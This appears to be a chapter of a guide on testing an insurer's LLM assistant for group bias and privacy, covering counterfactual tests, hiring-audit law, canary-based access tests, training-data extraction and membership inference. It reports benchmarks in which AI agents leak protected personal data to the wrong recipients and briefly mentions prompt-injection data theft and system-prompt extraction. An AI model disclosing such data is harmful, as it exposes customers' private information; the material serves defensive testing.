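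*LangFair* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) describes free software for running such tests. The company supplies a sample of its prompts and access to the model. The software generates the responses, creates counterfactual pairs by swapping words such as "he" and "she", and calculates the measures that suit the company's use. For free text, it can compare the tone or wording of the two responses. It can ignore the swapped words, so that "he drove his car" and "she drove her car" count as the same response.

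Two answers to the same open-ended question can differ widely, so low similarity alone is not evidence of bias. The insurer should compare the similarity within its pairs with the similarity between two answers given under the same name.

Word lists work well for "he" and "she" but badly for age or disability, which people mention in many different ways. The method covers only single exchanges, not long conversations, and Bouchard sets no pass marks. For public chatbots, whose inputs nobody can list in advance, Bouchard recommends monitoring live responses and flagging suspicious ones for people to review.

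### Where group bias hardly arises

If the insurer used a model to sort supplier invoices into "repairs", "legal fees" and "office costs", the model's decisions would not favour or harm any person. In Bouchard's scheme, sorting that involves no data about people needs no test for unfair decisions. A company can focus on other risks, provided that it records why it skipped the test.

A second exemption, for applications whose prompts contain no words that reveal a person's group, is riskier. Bouchard notes that this condition, called *fairness through unawareness*, makes a model much less likely to treat groups differently, but the college experiment shows that a model can respond to an indirect clue. The insurer should still test any application that decides what people receive, even if it has removed names and titles from the prompts.

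Some differences in a model's answers are correct. Medical advice, for example, can properly depend on a patient's sex, so a counterfactual test that required identical answers would penalise a good health assistant.

### Missing data about groups

To calculate a selection-rate ratio from live decisions, the insurer must know which group each customer belongs to. It has no reason to ask car insurance customers their ethnicity, and privacy law limits what it may record. It can guess from names, but many people of Turkish descent have German names, and people may change their surnames when they marry.

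Gerchick and colleagues show how much uncertainty missing data can cause. They calculate the lowest and highest possible rate for a group by supposing that everyone whose group is unknown belongs to it, and that the tool selected none or all of them. Suppose a tool selected 45 of 100 known members of a group, while another 50 applicants gave no information:

lowest rate = 45 / (100 + 50) = 30%

highest rate = (45 + 50) / (100 + 50) = 63%

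If the most favoured group's rate is 60%, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.50 to 1.06. The reported ratio of 0.75 looks precise only because it leaves out a third of the people who might belong to the group. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that these limits are extreme, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group.

Counterfactual tests avoid the problem because the tester assigns the group. They cannot fully replace live comparisons, since the tester also chooses the clues that indicate the group. One practical arrangement is to run counterfactual tests before every release and, once a year, invite a sample of customers to state their background, though those who answer may differ from those who don't.

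### Definitions that conflict

Even with complete data, two reasonable definitions of fairness can require different decisions. Suppose 1,000 customers in each of two groups ask an insurer for refunds. The insurer owes money to 600 people in the first group and 400 in the second, perhaps because more people in the second group pay late and mistake two payments in one month for a double charge. An assistant that makes no mistakes approves refunds for 60% of the first group and 40% of the second. Its error rate is zero for both groups, but its selection-rate ratio is 0.67 (40% divided by 60%), so it would fail a test that requires equal selection rates.

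To pay half of each group, the assistant would have to refuse 100 people who are owed money and pay 100 who are not. Most people would call that less fair, so for refunds the insurer should compare how often the assistant makes errors in each group. Goodwill payments have no correct amount, so for those the insurer has to compare how often the assistant pays each group or use counterfactual pairs.

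The choice is harder when the "correct" answers may themselves be unfair. If claims staff have treated one group harshly for years, an assistant that reproduces their decisions will have low error rates for every group when those decisions are counted as correct. Comparing error rates would therefore miss the harsh treatment, which a comparison of approval rates could reveal.

*Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) uses the well-known example of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant in the United States will reoffend, to show that definitions of fairness can conflict. If the program's warnings are right equally often for Black and White defendants, its error rates for the two groups cannot also be equal. A company has to choose a definition before it tests, because otherwise it can pick whichever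 measure gives the better result.

### Practitioners and users

Boufaied and colleagues interviewed 26 people who build AI software, with projects in 23 countries. Fairness was often a lower priority than the model's performance, deadlines and missing features. Some participants at first confused fairness with accuracy. Teams checked for fairness in different ways, and they reported unclear definitions, little support for choosing measures, and too little time.

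These problems probably reinforce each other. Boufaied and colleagues quote a requirement that a loan system must treat applicants "fairly regardless of their financial background". A developer cannot test that, especially since a lender has good reason to consider income. A requirement that the insurer could test would name the decision, the groups, the measure and the largest acceptable gap. For example, changing a customer's name from German to Turkish must not change the rate of goodwill offers by more than 2 points. Such a requirement is also harder to postpone than a general wish to be fair, because a team can schedule the test like any other.

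The interviews covered AI in general and show how practitioners described their work, not how fair their products were. They help explain why survey answers about fairness testing can mean such different things.

Developers also have trouble imagining unfairness they have never experienced. In earlier research, people with disabilities reviewed AI-generated images and noticed that they mostly showed disabled people in wheelchairs, and as sad, lonely and inactive. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system to help ordinary users look for such problems and report them in a form developers can use.

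Deng and colleagues first watched 11 people test the image generator Stable Diffusion. One asked for "an African man and his car", suspected a pattern in how the program drew possessions, and devised what was in effect a counterfactual test, trying the same request set in the United States and then in Africa. People found more when they drew on places they had lived or jobs they knew, but most did not think to do so until the researchers suggested it. All 11 found it helpful to see two results side by side.

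The finished system guides users through comparing outputs, discussing them with others and writing a report. In a three-week study, 45 people used it to examine Stable Diffusion, and 10 industry practitioners then reviewed the results. The practitioners found the reports insightful and could imagine using the system in their own work, but this is weaker evidence than showing that it had improved a product. The method also suits images better than text decisions, because a user can see a stereotype in a picture at once, while a customer who receives €24 cannot know that others received €31.

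The insurer could pay a group of Portuguese-speaking customers to try the test copy and compare its replies in both languages. They might notice that it addresses them too informally or misunderstands a common expression. Their reports would not show how often each problem occurs, but the team could measure that by turning each report into a set of pairs.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires many employers to test hiring software for bias. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, the law took effect on 1 January 2023 and enforcement began on 5 July that year. The law covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. This can include a language model that screens résumés.

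An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year, and must publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates selection-rate ratios, which the law calls impact ratios, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the overall median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

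Of the 391 employers checked in *Null Compliance* (2024), 18 had posted audits and 13 had posted notices. The others had not necessarily broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers their tools. The law applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement.

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits and found 116 from July 2023 to early November 2024, in 44 reports. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. None of the low ratios came from comparing men and women alone. The published audits may give too favourable a picture, because employers with poor results have a reason to decide that the law does not cover their tools.

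Many of the audits were also of poor quality. In 83%, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Under Gerchick and colleagues' extreme assumption about these applicants, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, compared with 28% under the assumption that they had the same demographic mix as the other applicants. Some auditors used invented test data, and in at least one case a random number generator had produced the scores, so they contained no information about the tool.

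The law also lets an employer rely on data pooled from other companies that use the same tool, even if little or none of the data comes from the employer's own hiring. This is a serious weakness when the tool is a language model. Karvonen and Marks found that adding a description of one company to the prompt could create a bias that was absent without it, so an audit based on other companies' data might miss the bias.

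Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law was weak for at least the first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller, who called the enforcement "ineffective". The city had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% never reached the responsible department.

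The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) reported that the department had more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and an interest in algorithmic decisions. WilmerHale advises companies to expect more aggressive enforcement. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

### Colorado's change of direction

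In 2024, Colorado passed a law that would have required companies in many fields to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. The state replaced it with a narrower law on 14 May 2026. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

The replacement covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, including those on jobs, loans and insurance. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), companies must tell people when they use such a tool and explain its role within 30 days of an unfavourable decision. People can correct wrong personal data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision. The legislature's summary lists no duty to audit for bias.

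These rights help individuals more than they help anyone detect a pattern of unfair treatment. A customer who learns that software contributed to her low offer can ask for a review, but she cannot see what other people were offered. Companies still have a reason to run fairness tests, because people can sue under existing discrimination law, and the new act sets out how courts should divide the blame between a tool's developer and the company using it.

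Colorado's new AI law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay it, but on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave the January date. California's new rules on automated decisions also start on 1 January 2027.

Colorado may enforce its law on automated decisions leniently at first. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports that the state's attorney general plans to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. The Chamber wants the rules to include a grace period of at least twelve months, because the attorney general's stated plan does not bind the state.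 Until 2030, the attorney general must also give a company 60 days to correct a violation, where possible, before taking action.

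## Testing for privacy

To test for privacy, a team has to know what information the application holds, who is allowed to see each item, and everywhere its outputs can go. The insurer's assistant puts personal data into its replies to customers, its tool calls, its logs and the text it sends to the model's supplier.

### How personal data escapes

IMDA names four sources of leaks: training data that the model has memorised, retrieval, what users type, and the application's configuration. The table adapts this list to the insurer and adds another source, the inference of facts that nobody stated.

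| Route | Example at the insurer | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised training data | A model trained on old claims completes a claimant's phone number | Extraction test, membership inference |
| Retrieval that ignores permissions | The search returns the file of another customer with the same surname | Access test with two accounts |
| Memory carried between users | The assistant repeats something the previous customer told it | Two conversations in a row, with a made-up fact in the first |
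| Logs and suppliers | Any developer can read medical claims in an error log | Search of every log and outgoing request for a planted record |
| Inference | The assistant sees that a car has hand controls and tells a repair shop that the owner is disabled | Matching files with and without the clue |

These leaks need no attacker, although prompt injection can steal data too, as in the EchoLeak case.

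The simplest protection, which IMDA recommends, is to remove sensitive data before it reaches the application. The assistant needs payment dates to handle a refund, but not medical reports, and it cannot leak a report it cannot fetch. Customers may also get the model to repeat its system prompt, so the prompt should contain no passwords.

### The access test

The insurer creates two test customers, Lena Brandt and Jonas Brandt, who have the same surname and separate policies. It then tests whether Jonas can obtain any information from Lena's file.

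1. **Plant canary records.** A *canary record* is a made-up record whose appearance in an output proves a leak. Lena gets an address in a street that does not exist, an invented phone number, and an injury claim with the reference QX-7714. Each part of her file has its own canary, so a leak also reveals its source.
2. **Check that the assistant can find them.** The tester logs in as Lena and asks for her address and her claim. If the assistant cannot find them even for her, a clean result for Jonas proves nothing.
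3. **Ask from the other account.** The tester logs in as Jonas and asks for Lena's data directly ("What is Lena Brandt's phone number?"), indirectly ("Has anyone else in my family claimed for an injury?") and as a form to fill in ("Name: Lena Brandt, phone:"). Some requests are ordinary questions about Jonas's own policy.
4. **Search everything automatically.** Code looks for the canaries in the replies, the retrieved text and the tool calls, ignoring spaces and hyphens. It also flags any tool call that contains Lena's customer number.

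Suppose 300 requests from Jonas's account give these results:

| Place searched | Requests in which Lena's data appeared |
|---|---|
| Replies to Jonas | 0 |
| Tool calls | 6 |
| Text retrieved for the model | 21 |

The search gave the model Lena's file 21 times, and only the model's choice of words kept it from Jonas. A tester who read only the replies would miss this, record a pass, and estimate by the rule of three that the true leak rate was probably below 1%. The insurer needs to limit the search to the logged-in customer's documents. An engineer can then call the search directly under Jonas's identity and confirm that it returns none of Lena's documents.

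A canary search misses answers that give false personal details. If the assistant tells Jonas that Lena lives at 12 Station Road, which is false, no canary appears, even though the assistant did not refuse to disclose her address. IMDA suggests counting such attempted disclosures separately. The test also needs legitimate requests, such as Lena asking for her own address, to catch over-refusal.

The test should cover every language the application supports. IMDA describes a manufacturer's internal chatbot whose safeguards could pass in English but fail in Chinese. Language matters when the protection depends on a prompt or a filter, but not when the database itself blocks access to a file.

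*Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) explains why retrieval so often causes leaks: a search ranks documents by their relevance to the question, regardless of whether the user has permission to see them. In the paper's tests, a search without permission checks returned data belonging to another organisation or department in 98% to 100% of attempts. Adding the checks eliminated the leaks. Arceo and Narsing work at Red Hat and were testing an architecture they had built. The high figure is unsurprising, since an unrestricted search doesn't filter anything out, and it doesn't show how many companies have forgotten the checks.

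The timing of the access check affects the quality of the answers. If the software first finds the ten best matches and then removes other customers' documents, it may leave the model with one document or none. Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that apply the restriction during the search. After this repair, the insurer should rerun its retrieval tests as well as the access test.

Permissions can also change during a conversation. Suppose a claims handler uses an internal version of the assistant to open a file, and a manager then takes her off the case. The earlier messages still contain the file. The insurer can test for this by withdrawing a test employee's permission halfway through a conversation and checking whether the assistant still answers questions about the file.

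### Memory, logs and suppliers

To test memory, the tester logs in as Lena and mentions a made-up fact that is not in her file, such as an accident on a fictional road. She ends the conversation, logs in as Jonas and asks related questions. She repeats the test with both conversations open at once. She also repeats it with two customers asking identical questions, because some applications reuse saved answers.

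*PrivacyFlow* (2026) reports that no earlier privacy benchmark follows a single agent through a sequence of tasks, so existing scores mostly describe agents that start each task afresh. These benchmarks offer little help to a company whose assistant retains information about customers, and it needs its own test.

Logs need a separate search because a canary can reach them without appearing in any reply. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) simulated a company with three isolated departments and measured leakage through shared logs separately from leakage through answers. After the access test, the insurer can search its error reports, analytics tools and backups for QX-7714 and list who can open each one. It can also delete Lena's account, wait until the promised storage period ends, and search again.

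The insurer can record exactly what it sends its supplier and check that the text contains no more than the model needs. Because it cannot search the supplier's computers, its only assurance about what happens afterwards is the contract and whatever evidence the supplier provides.

### Extraction tests

A language model can memorise parts of its training text and repeat them later. This matters to a company that *fine-tunes* a model, or trains an existing model further on its own data. In an extraction test, the tester gives the model the words that came before a phone number in the training data and checks whether it produces the number.

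A test for leaked training data has to distinguish real data from made-up data that looks real. If a model continues the phrase "please send an email to", it will nearly always produce something that looks like an address. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) therefore counts only values that appear in the training data. In its tests, the older model GPT-J-6B received a blank email header 5,000 times. Its replies contained 374 distinct addresses from the Enron emails in the model's training data.

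Suppose the insurer wants to fine-tune a model on old claim letters. Before training, it can invent 200 customers as canaries, add 100 to the letters and hold back the other 100. If the trained model correctly completes the phone numbers of 12 customers in the first group and none in the second, it has memorised those numbers rather than guessed them. The insurer has to plan this test in advance because it cannot add canaries after training.

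Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) ran a larger version of this test in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the training data of four small models, repeating each one between 1 and 50 times. Llama 3.2 1B leaked 16% of the values that appeared five times, 64% of those that appeared ten times and 95% of those that appeared 20 times. Gemma 3 1B leaked almost none of the values that appeared ten times but 62% of those that appeared 50 times. The insurer could therefore reduce the risk by removing duplicate letters, but it could not rely on another model's results to decide how many repetitions were safe.

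They also tried *differential privacy*, a training method that limits how much any one example can change the model and adds random noise. It reduced successful extractions to zero in 9,600 attempts, but it also made the models much less accurate. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Llama's score fell from 79% to 47%, and that of another model, VaultGemma, fell from 54% to 32%. The test has three possible answers, so VaultGemma did no better than chance.

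Results from real records are less regular. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned models on 26,306 German hospital reports to write follow-up plans. The models could reproduce some patients' names, even though the names appeared only in the input text and never in the plans the models were trained to write. A name's frequency in the reports explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the models reproduced it.

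This is consistent with the experiment with planted data, in which extraction rose from 0% to 98% as Noor and colleagues repeated the same 50 values more often in the training of one model. Repetition makes a given value easier to extract, but real names also differ in where they appear and whether they help with the task. The insurer should therefore not assume that a customer who appears only once is safe.

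The hospital study also shows why a test needs a baseline. Szep and colleagues counted the distinct names in each model's output that matched any name in the records. They found 1,334 for the fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and 719 for the same model without fine-tuning, even though the records were private. Many of the 719 were presumably common German names.

### Membership inference

*Membership inference* means guessing whether a particular record was in the training data. This can be harmful even if nobody can extract the record. If the insurer trained a model only on suspected fraud cases, learning that Lena's file was among them would reveal that the insurer had suspected her.

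Researchers often summarise an attack by its *AUC*, the probability that the attack ranks a random member of the training data above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. Because AUC is an average, it can obscure the cases that matter. Suppose an attacker has a list of 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 were in the training data.

| | Members found (true-positive rate) | Non-members wrongly flagged (false-positive rate) | People flagged | Share of flags that are right |
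|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 50% | 10% | 10,400 | 5% |
| Attack B | 5% | 0.01% | 60 | 83% |

Attack A finds ten times as many members as Attack B, but its flags are nearly worthless because 95% of the people it flags are not members. Attack B exposes about 50 people with some confidence. Testers should therefore report the true-positive rate at a low, fixed false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or less.

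The largest study of these attacks found limited success on models trained in the usual way. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to compare how models behave with and without a given record. For models trained once on each record, with an amount of data suited to their size, the AUC stayed below 0.7. Training one model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74.

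Fine-tuning can carry more risk because it often repeats a small set of records several times. Test results vary greatly with the attack and the training. In one set of results from *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026), older attacks found between 10% and 18% of the training records at a false-positive rate of 10%, where guessing would find 10%. Noor and colleagues used the newer attack from that paper and measured AUCs above 0.96 on several fine-tuned models, but between 0.51 and 0.74 when they trained the models under matched conditions.

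A low membership score does not show that a model is safe from extraction. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, proved that a limit on either membership inference risk or extraction risk does not limit the other. Suppose training raises the chance that a model completes Lena's phone number from one in a trillion to one in a million. The increase is strong evidence that her record was in the training data, but an attacker would still need about a million attempts to get the number. Conversely, a model may recite a well-known text every time, even if this training hardly changed the text's probability.

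Experiments also suggest that membership attacks are a poor guide to what can be extracted. Of the 1,000 records that Hayes and colleagues' attack most confidently identified as members, 713 were members, but even the easiest of those to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. In Noor and colleagues' study, the newer membership attack was barely better than chance at predicting which planted values the model would output. If the insurer is worried about phone numbers, it should therefore test for them directly by trying to extract them.

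### Companies that only rent a model

The insurer's supplier trained its model before the insurer became a customer. As long as the supplier does not train on the insurer's conversations, the customer files are not in the model, so no extraction test will find them. The insurer should focus its testing on access, memory and logs.

However, rented models have memorised other people's text. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that researchers extracted near-verbatim passages of books from commercial models. They did not need to bypass the safeguards of Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 3 to do so. They tested only 14 books and warn against general conclusions. For an insurer's assistant, memorisation is mainly a copyright risk, but the assistant might also repeat personal information from the public web.

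A customer cannot easily investigate a supplier's training data. The strongest membership attacks need the probabilities a model assigns to words, and according to Liu and colleagues, OpenAI's interface for GPT-5 and Anthropic's for Claude do not provide them. The insurer can ask for the supplier's own test results.

If the insurer fine-tunes the rented model on its claims, it knows what is in the new training data, can plant canaries, and should run extraction tests before anyone uses the model. But it can no longer control access record by record, because the model does not store each customer's data separately. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that only people allowed to see all the data used to fine-tune a model should be able to use it. Under this rule, no customer could use a model fine-tuned on other customers' claims. The rule is strict,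 but it is a good reason to keep personal data in a database with permission checks and let the assistant retrieve it.

### Disclosures that are wrong only in context

Many privacy filters look for patterns, such as the 16 digits of a card number or the @ in an email address. They are fast and work well on data with a fixed format. They can miss names and health details in ordinary sentences, such as "she crashed after an epileptic seizure", because these have no fixed format.

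Even perfect detection of personal data would not establish whether a disclosure was wrong. Lena and the claims handler may see her medical claim, but the repair shop may not. Whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms people shared it. Privacy researchers call this idea *contextual integrity*, a term from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum.

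To test this, the insurer must decide what each recipient may know. Suppose the assistant writes to a repair shop to arrange an appointment. The tester marks Lena's registration number and the damage as necessary, and the seizure and her unpaid premium as forbidden. An LLM judge then checks the letter for each of the four facts. The test also counts missing necessary facts, because otherwise an empty letter would pass.

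To test for inference, the tester adds a clue to the file instead of a fact. Only one of the two versions lists hand controls in the car, and neither mentions a disability. If only that version produces a letter that calls Lena disabled, the assistant has inferred and disclosed a disability that a search for stored data would not have found.

Agents used to be very bad at protecting confidential data. In 2025, Salesforce's researchers used their CRMArena-Pro benchmark to test agents on simulated sales and customer service work, and reported that the agents had near-zero awareness of confidentiality. Telling the agents to protect confidential data helped, but often made them worse at their tasks.

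*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 125 office scenarios, normally with four facts to pass on and four to withhold. The share of cases in which a model disclosed at least one fact it should have withheld ranged from 16% to 51%. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate but conveyed only 53% of the necessary facts, while GPT-5 conveyed 93% and leaked in 28% of cases. The models generally leaked less to outsiders than to colleagues, and more to superiors than to subordinates, so an insurer that tests only letters to outside firms may miss leaks within the company.

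Models that conveyed more of the needed information tended to leak more, but the correlation was only 0.40, so most of the variation in leakage remains unexplained. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tested 15 agents that operate a computer and found that leakage differed by more than 80 percentage points among agents that were about equally good at their tasks. A company can therefore find a capable agent that leaks much less than its rivals, but it has to measure leakage to do so.

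The most recent large test is *AgentCIScope* by Guo, Chen and colleagues (October 2026). It has 936 tasks in which agents read and write data in applications such as email, calendars and shared documents. The table shows how often an agent sent at least one protected item to someone who should not have received it.

| Model and the software that ran it | Leaked on the first run | Leaked at least once in five runs |
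|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenClaw | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenClaw | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI Agents SDK | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google ADK | 94.4% | 98.2% |

These rates are far higher than they would be in an ordinary office. Guo and colleagues worded the tasks to encourage oversharing and kept only those on which another agent, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked information. They also did not show the agents the privacy rules. Comparisons between the rates are more useful than the rates themselves. For example, the same model's leak rate was 8 to 11 percentage points higher in one piece of software than in another.

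Leakage depended even more on the kind of information. On average, agents leaked 17% of credit card details, but 77% of booking details and 85% of personal preferences. Filters that look for card numbers therefore cover the data that agents already leak least.

### Measured leakage and compliance on paper

In the HFS survey, 55% of companies said they measured "privacy compliance". That could mean running access tests every night or only keeping signed contracts on file. A contract may require the supplier to delete conversations after 30 days, and an impact assessment may list unauthorised access as a risk, but neither shows whether one person can read another's file. Even an application that never leaks data can break the law if the company had no right to collect the data or keeps it for too long.

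Good paperwork can still help testers decide where to look. In *PRIVY*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied whether people without privacy expertise could produce a useful privacy assessment. They asked 24 practitioners to examine an imaginary product, either a meeting assistant or a tool for choosing who sees a social media post. Each person had 25 minutes to describe three risks and 15 minutes to propose remedies. Half used a written template, and half used a version in which a language model offered suggestions. Thirteen privacy experts then rated the results without knowing which version each person had used.

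On a scale from 1 to 6, the experts rated the relevance of the risks at an average of 5.1 with the language model and 4.1 with the template, and their severity at 5.5 and 4.5. They rated the effectiveness of the remedies lower, at 3.9 across both versions, just below "slightly agree", while the practitioners considered their remedies effective for 78% of the risks. Everyone used a tool, so the study cannot show how much the template itself helped. The product was also imaginary, so there were no actual leaks to find. The results suggest that the insurer's own developers could draw up a sensible list of risks for testing, but that an expert should review their remedies.

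European data protection authorities expect a company to be able to demonstrate that it follows the law. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the insurer should be able to show:

- what personal data the assistant uses, for what purpose and on what legal basis;
- an impact assessment, if the use is likely to create a high risk for people, covering why the processing is necessary, what could go wrong and what the insurer does about it;
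- contracts that limit what suppliers may do with the data;
- suitable security measures, and a process for regularly testing whether they work.

Dated results of the access test, including failures and repairs, are much better evidence than a statement that access controls exist.

The European Data Protection Board, made up of the EU's national data protection authorities, added advice on AI models in a December 2024 opinion. A supplier that claims a model trained on personal data is anonymous has to show that the likelihood of anyone obtaining personal data from the model is insignificant, and authorities can review its tests for extraction and membership inference. The board also expects a company that deploys someone else's model to make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer used personal data unlawfully to build it. The insurer cannot inspect the training data, but it can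 ask where the data came from and check whether an authority or court has found a violation.

Benchmarks do not settle these legal questions. Guo and colleagues linked each protected item in their test to a provision of a privacy law, such as the GDPR's article on security, but they used a language model to check the links. A leak rate for items linked to a provision is a reason to consult a lawyer, but it does not establish that a company broke the law.

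### When privacy conflicts with other tests

To compare goodwill payments between ethnic groups, the insurer needs data on customers' ethnicity, which has special protection under the GDPR. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, allows some use of this data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems, under strict conditions. Its list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but not for car insurance.

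Counterfactual tests with invented customers avoid much of the conflict. If the insurer also surveys volunteers about their background, it should store the answers where the assistant cannot reach them and show analysts only group totals. Very small groups need care, since an average for two people reveals a lot about both. These limits reduce precision, but the insurer avoids building a permanent register of its customers' ethnicity.

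Monitoring is harder to reconcile with privacy. The insurer needs a detailed log of each conversation to find the cause of a wrong refund. At 20,000 conversations a day, three months of logs contain 1.8 million conversations, many with parts of customer files attached. Anyone who can read these logs can see more than the assistant may show any customer. If the insurer uses another supplier's LLM judge to grade conversations, that supplier receives the data too.

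Removing names and numbers from the log helps, but filters miss some personal details, and the edited conversations make less realistic tests. Deleting everything quickly can destroy the record of an error before anyone reports it, because customers may not notice for months. One compromise is to keep full conversations for 30 days and, for a year, a shorter record of the time, the tool called, the amount and an internal file number. The insurer could then trace an old refund but might not be able to tell why the assistant approved it.

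## Who tests, when, and why tested systems still fail

Testing protects customers only if someone has the time to do it and the authority to delay a launch when the results are bad. In many companies, nobody clearly has both. Even companies that test before release often report failures afterwards.

### Who does the testing

Several groups could test the insurer's assistant. The developers know its weak points and can fix faults quickly, but they tend to test the situations they anticipated when building it. The quality team specializes in testing other people's software but may never have tested a program whose answers vary. Security staff can attack the assistant, and risk and compliance staff can decide how many wrong refunds are tolerable. An outside firm is more independent than any of them but has to learn the insurer's refund rules first.

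HFS Research, in its survey of 101 US quality and technology leaders, asked who was responsible for the quality of AI.

| Who owns AI quality | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| Several teams, with no single owner | 29% |
| Data science or machine learning team | 22% |
| Quality team | 15% |
| Risk, compliance or governance | 12% |
| The team that developed the application | 10% |
| Nobody clearly accountable | 8% |
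| Security | 5% |

HFS adds the 29% and the 8% and concludes that 37% of companies have no function accountable for quality. It recommends naming a single owner. But sharing the work is sensible, because few people can both find security flaws in a payment tool and judge whether a condolence message sounds cold. The danger is that each team assumes another has the authority to stop a launch. HFS did not ask who had that authority, so some of the 29% may share the work without this problem.

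HFS also sees a conflict of interest when data scientists check a model they built. The conflict is smaller at a company that rents its model, since its data scientists have no stake in the supplier's work, though they may still be judging their own prompts and retrieval.

Smaller companies may have little choice but to have developers do the testing. Lu and colleagues surveyed 27 companies with AI products and found that 19 (70%) left testing to developers as a side task. This is consistent with the 10% in the HFS table, because the person who runs the tests need not be the one responsible for quality. Several of the researchers work at MiraclePlus, a start-up accelerator, so the sample may include many young companies with no quality team.

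Even an honest developer can miss a fault when testing her own work, because the misunderstanding that caused it also shapes the test. If she believes that two payments in one month always mean a double charge, she will write that into both the assistant and the expected answers. That is a good reason to have claims staff write the expected answers, as the insurer did in its refund test.

At most companies HFS surveyed, the quality team's budget and staff have also lagged behind its growing workload. Over the previous 18 to 24 months, the team had taken on AI validation at 65% of companies and security testing at 57%. Only 24% said that budget and staff had fully kept pace. Another 48% had received some extra resources but not enough, 23% had received none, and 6% had seen their budget or staff shrink.

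Applause, a company that sells software testing, reported more encouraging results in *The State of Digital Quality in Testing AI 2026* (2026). In its survey, 30% of respondents said their budget for testing AI had grown faster than their budget for developing it, while 23% said the reverse and 10% had no dedicated testing budget. Both surveys can be right, since a testing budget can grow faster than a development budget and still be too small. Quality leaders are also unlikely to report that their budgets are ample.

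### Who does the red teaming

In Applause's *State of Digital Quality in AI 2025* (2025), 32.5% of the 619 people who answered a question about testing techniques used red teaming. In 2026, Applause listed human and automated red teaming separately, and 39% of organisations used people while 23% used automated tools. Some may have used both, so between 39% and 62% did some red teaming.

Red teaming seems to have become more common, but respondents may also have ticked more options because the list was longer. Applause recruited some respondents from uTest, its own community of testers, who probably work with companies that test more than average. The lower figure in the HFS survey, 26%, covered only ad hoc red teaming.

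Applause also asked who performs these tests and reports that some companies rely on the feature's original developers. This is a poor arrangement, particularly for security, because a developer who has written "never open another customer's file" in the system prompt may think the problem is solved, while an outsider will ask what happens if the model doesn't follow that instruction. The insurer's own security engineer can run the permission tests, which have definite answers. The insurer has a better case for paying outsiders to test attacks on goodwill payments, where skill matters more.

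Applause recommends testing with both specialists and ordinary users. It sells access to both, but the advice is reasonable because a fraud investigator knows how people inflate claims, while a teenager may type something no investigator would think of.

### The release gate and the first weeks

A *release gate* is a rule that an application may not go live until it has passed specified tests. Someone needs the authority to enforce it, even when the sales department has already announced a launch date. According to HFS, 31% of companies had a formal framework for validating AI in production use, 42% were piloting one, and 28% had not started.

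Applause describes a credit card provider that delayed a chatbot's launch after hearing from testers. The chatbot was meant to recommend restaurants to the provider's customers, but it often ignored the cuisine people had asked for and misunderstood words such as "fancy" and "romantic".

After the assistant passes the gate, the insurer could release it in stages. The assistant could first draft replies that staff compare with their own, then be opened to 1% of customers, then 10%. The table shows how often a fault would occur at each stage.

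| Customers with access | Conversations a day | Fault in 1 of 100 conversations | Fault in 1 of 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 2 a day | Once in 50 days |
| 10% | 2,000 | 20 a day | Once in 5 days |
| 100% | 20,000 | 200 a day | 2 a day |

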